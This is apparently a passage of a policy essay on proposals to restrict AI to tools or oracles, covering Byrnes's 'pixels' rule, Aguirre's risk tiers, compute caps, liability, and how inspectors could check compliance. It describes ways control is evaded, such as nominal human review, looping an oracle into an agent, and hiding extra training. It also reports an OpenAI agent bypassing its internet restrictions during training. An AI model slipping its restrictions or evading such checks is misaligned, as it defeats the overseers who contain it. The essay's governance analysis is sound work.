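Byrnes's best reason is that people will have to agree on a limit eventually. However powerful a safe design becomes, somebody can build a more powerful one by leaving out a safety feature. He would set the limit at oracles because they could already help people invent technology and think clearly about decisions. One commenter replied that no such limit would last, because an unrestricted agent will always outperform a person with an oracle, and only a world run by a single AI is stable. If that is right,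 limits on agents would fail too. Byrnes told another commenter that he was only comparing two agreements, and that the comparison was pointless if both were impossible.

Byrnes also wanted a technical barrier between permitted and forbidden AI. A rogue employee could delete the code that makes a well-behaved agent ask for permission. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work, though he thought the barrier was probably not very high. Auto-GPT showed that it is very low for language models. It is higher if the owner keeps the model on its own machines and accepts only questions that people type.

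Byrnes proposed the rule "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." An outside auditor could check compliance with this rule more easily than whether an agent's goals are modest enough. Byrnes would apply it only to general systems that model the world, so factory robots would remain legal. One commenter's objection that even an oracle has to change the voltages in its own transistors is a quibble, because an auditor would know what the rule meant.

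A more serious objection is that people can remain in the loop in name only. Suppose an oracle displays 1,000 share orders a day and a clerk types them into a trading system. In an eight-hour day he has about 29 seconds per order, so he will type whatever appears, and the oracle will run the fund without breaking the rule. The company could also replace the clerk with a camera and a small program that enters the orders, so an auditor would have to examine everything that happens to them after they appear on the screen.

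It is also unclear which systems the rule covers. One commenter imagined a government or company that had spent years upgrading a narrow AI. If the owner were told that the next upgrade would make the AI general, it would insist that the AI was still narrow, especially if a competitor was catching up. Another reader asked whether Siri would become an agent if it could call a hospital. Byrnes said it definitely would, and that an oracle probably wouldn't have an internet connection at all. By that standard, a chatbot that searches the web is not an oracle either.

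Byrnes added a note in 2022 saying that the essay has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking. His argument that people must set a limit somewhere still seems sound, but the "pixels" rule is much less precise than it looks. Another reader suggested limiting access to computer chips instead, because few factories make the advanced ones and large computing centres use a lot of electricity. The same reader warned that this could backfire if unused chips piled up and somebody later used them all at once.

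### Closing the gates

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) develops a rule that relies partly on chips. Aguirre is chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means carrying out long tasks with little human oversight, generality means handling many kinds of task, and intelligence means matching human experts. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous.

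The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sorted AI systems into tiers by how many of the three properties they have. It placed OpenAI's o3, a general model with expert-level reasoning, in Tier 2. Aguirre's version a month later used the same tiers with slightly different requirements.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
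|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Developer registers with a national authority | Authority approves a safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Authority approves a safety plan | Safety case guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and the system has an off-switch that nobody can remove |
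| 4 | Any system over the computing limits | Forbidden until countries agree to raise the limits | Forbidden until countries agree to raise the limits |

Aguirre's slogan is to close the gates to artificial general intelligence, but his table bans outright only systems over the computing limits. Developers could build a Tier 3 system if they could show that it was safe. The strictness of this rule depends on the standard of proof. The institute's version required a mathematical proof that the system would never resist being turned off. Aguirre says engineers can currently prove such properties only for quite short programs, so this requirement amounts to a ban for now. His own version requires a guaranteed limit on risk, which leaves more to the regulators' judgement.

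Tier 4 starts at 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) of training or 10^20 FLOP per second of operation. Aguirre estimates that about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips perform 10^18 FLOP per second when running a model, so the speed limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 chips. The training limit counts all the computation that went into a model. If a company uses 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then another 2 × 10^26 to train a small one on its answers, the small model's total is 1.1 × 10^27, which exceeds the limit.

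No AI system had reached the limit of 10^27 FLOP when Aguirre wrote, but the limit will become less useful as training methods improve. He cites a study which found that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at the same rate, a system that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need about 10^25 in five years, because 2.5^5 is about 98. Aguirre accepts that regulators might have to keep lowering the limit. He also says that limiting computation probably won't prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low.

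### Making agents expensive

Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would start with liability. Under ordinary American law, victims usually have to prove that a developer was at fault. Aguirre would make developers of Tier 3 systems strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if no one proved fault. Liability would also be joint, so victims could claim from every company responsible, and executives could face criminal charges for the worst misconduct. A developer could return to the ordinary rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed safe, or that it uses little computing power.

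Suppose an agent would earn a company $60 million a year more than a tool would, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. If victims can prove fault one time in five, the company's expected liability is 0.01 × 0.2 × $10 billion, or $20 million a year, so it sells the agent. Under strict liability, its expected liability is $100 million a year, so it sells the tool.

This incentive weakens for the largest disasters. If the company is worth only $3 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected cost falls to $30 million and the agent is profitable again. Criminal penalties would help, but nobody can sue after a disaster that kills everyone. Aguirre agrees that regulation eventually has to take over from liability.

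His exemption for small systems is also risky. He would set its threshold at no more than a tenth of the computing limits. If regulators chose 10^26 FLOP and training methods kept getting 2.5 times more efficient each year, then in about two and a half years an agent as capable as one that needs 10^27 FLOP today would qualify for ordinary liability, however autonomous it was.

### What people would give up

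Aguirre thinks tools could supply almost everything people want from AGI. He notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation GPT-4 did. AI can make existing physicists and medical researchers more productive without replacing them. Several narrow programs could also work together under human supervision, as in Drexler's services. The Foresight Institute published a scenario based on the same idea, drawing on interviews with Aguirre and a dozen other experts, but presented it as one plausible future, not a forecast.

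He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer, and calls this a real drawback. He replies that people can still build AGI later, once it is safe, while a disaster might be irreversible. This is a good argument for a limit that everybody obeys. But if one country waits and another doesn't, the first gives up the benefits and still faces the danger.

Aguirre answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether people could manage powerful tools, in the chapter "Engineering the future" of *Keep The Future Human*. A person planning a chemical attack today has to find chemists willing to help, and a capable, obedient tool would remove that obstacle. He would therefore restrict the public release of powerful models, since users can strip out their safeguards. He also worries about personalised persuasion, and notes that society has so far failed to control social media. His rule against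 autonomous general AI would leave misuse of tools by their owners to other measures, such as limits on release.

### Tools that are easy to convert

The word "tool" is broader in these proposals than in Karnofsky's. Aguirre's tools include autonomous but narrow programs, such as a bot that bids in auctions. The Future of Life Institute defines Tool AI as any AI that people can control with a degree of assurance suited to its tier, so even an AGI would qualify if somebody proved it controllable.

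The two versions also define autonomy differently. The institute counted a system as autonomous if it could perform long tasks without much oversight. Aguirre added systems that somebody could easily make autonomous. The addition is necessary because otherwise a company could take a model out of its loop for an inspection and put it back afterwards. But it makes the tiers much stricter than his examples suggest. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking autonomy, which is reasonable, since even in a loop it could rarely finish a long task. The best models of 2026 often can, as METR's tests show. Given the right code, nearly every leading model would now count as autonomous, general and intelligent, and so would belong in Tier 3.

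The general-purpose oracles that Aguirre wants to permit might belong there too. He admits in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training models that plan badly, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either change would make an oracle less useful for advice, which is the main reason to want one. The same difficulty applies to LawZero's predictor, since its developers already plan to turn it into an agent with scaffold code.

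The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent* calls the increasingly common view of AI as an agent erroneous and says that AI is a tool. A company could make the same argument about its own products in court. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that rejects forecasts of a sudden leap in AI's abilities, says a technology has its effect only once people turn better methods into applications and the applications spread. If so, governments may have time to deal with particular harms as they appear, and a ban in advance would be harder to justify. The rapid growth in METR's figures does not settle whether governments have that time, because METR measures what agents can do in tests and not how widely people use them.

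### What an inspector could see

If a company claims that its new model only answers questions, what a government inspector could find out depends on the kind of rule she is enforcing.

A rule on training might forbid rewarding a model for the results of long tasks, since that tends to give the model goals. An inspector could read the company's records. Aguirre describes a stronger check, in which the training process produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation it used. With this proof, the inspector would know that the records of that run were accurate, but not whether the company had secretly trained the model further elsewhere. If turning a predictor into an agent took a thousandth of the original computation, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would need only another 10^22 FLOP, which is easy to hide. The inspector would also have to judge whether the permitted training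 could produce goals anyway, as training a model to imitate human writers can.

A rule on access would forbid connecting the model to anything that lets it act. This rule comes closest to the difference between a tool and an agent, and the inspector could check it by examining network connections, the surrounding code and logs of the commands the model ran. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also treats autonomy as something designers can set separately from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves.

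A certificate of this kind would cover only one product, but a customer could put the same model in a different program. Any customer who can send the model questions automatically can write a loop that carries out its answers. The company might notice this, because a loop may send hundreds of requests an hour, each containing the result of the last step, while a person types a few. Customers could try to avoid detection by spreading the requests over many accounts. If the company published the model for anyone to download, the inspector could not check how it was used, because people could run it on their own machines.

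A rule on computation is the easiest to enforce. ASML makes the lithography machines used to make advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips, so regulators would need the cooperation of only a few companies. Aguirre proposes chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence. If a licence covered 10^24 FLOP, a cluster performing 10^18 FLOP per second would use it up in about 12 days. Several governments could share control, for example by requiring signatures from any three of five.

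The inspector could also check where a chip is. If the chip answers a signal within ten milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. But none of these checks shows what the computation is for. Aguirre presents it as an advantage that regulators would need only usage figures, not access to the data or the models. With only those figures, the inspector couldn't tell an oracle that answers doctors' questions from an agent that breaks into hospitals.

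Combining the rules would work better than any one of them. The inspector could use the computing figures to find the few sites able to run the largest models, then examine the connections there. This could be quite effective while the most dangerous models need such sites, but it would become less so each year as the same abilities took less computation. It would not work for models that somebody had leaked or published.

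### What companies and governments did in 2026

Aguirre and his institute have since added to the proposal. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. It would also require outside review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system, unless people could obviously control it. In May, Aguirre published the essay series *A Better Path*. According to the launch text reposted by Donline (2026), the series proposes market incentives that favour controllable tools over autonomous agents. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he argued for purpose-built tools, limits on access and guardrails outside the model.

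Under Aguirre's plan, the American government would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The United States would then negotiate with China and other chip-making countries to create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and countries outside the agreement would lose access to the best chips.

Most other calls for slower development in 2026 did not propose limiting AI to tools. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for the option of a slowdown, according to the Future of Life Institute. In September Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that month that he wanted outside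 evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

A slowdown limits how fast companies build more capable agents, but it doesn't stop them from building agents. Still, inspectors enforcing a tools-only rule would need the kind of access Amodei offered evaluators. With it, they could see a model's training records and connections, which no regulator can see from outside.

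The White House showed much less interest in limits. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors. CBS News reported the same month that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to set up a channel on AI safety. The channel could help the two governments discuss an accident, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds. Aguirre thinks both countries have to decide for themselves that they don't want superintelligence. He notes that armies have chosen not to build forces of cloned soldiers, and that major powers have rarely been stopped from developing something they strongly want.

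Illinois went further than the federal government by requiring independent audits. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. The audits will therefore restrict agents only if a company's framework already does. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, while several industry groups opposed it. New York passed a similar requirement but dropped it during negotiations.

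No government seems to have adopted a rule that permits tools and forbids general-purpose agents. The closest example is a pause that OpenAI imposed on itself. The Press Trust of India reported in September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The pause separated what a model can work out from what it can do, much as a rule on access would, but OpenAI intended to end it once it had better safeguards.

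Aguirre expects governments to accept real limits only after an intense public campaign or a serious disaster caused by AI. The White House did not impose any in response to the break-in at Hugging Face.
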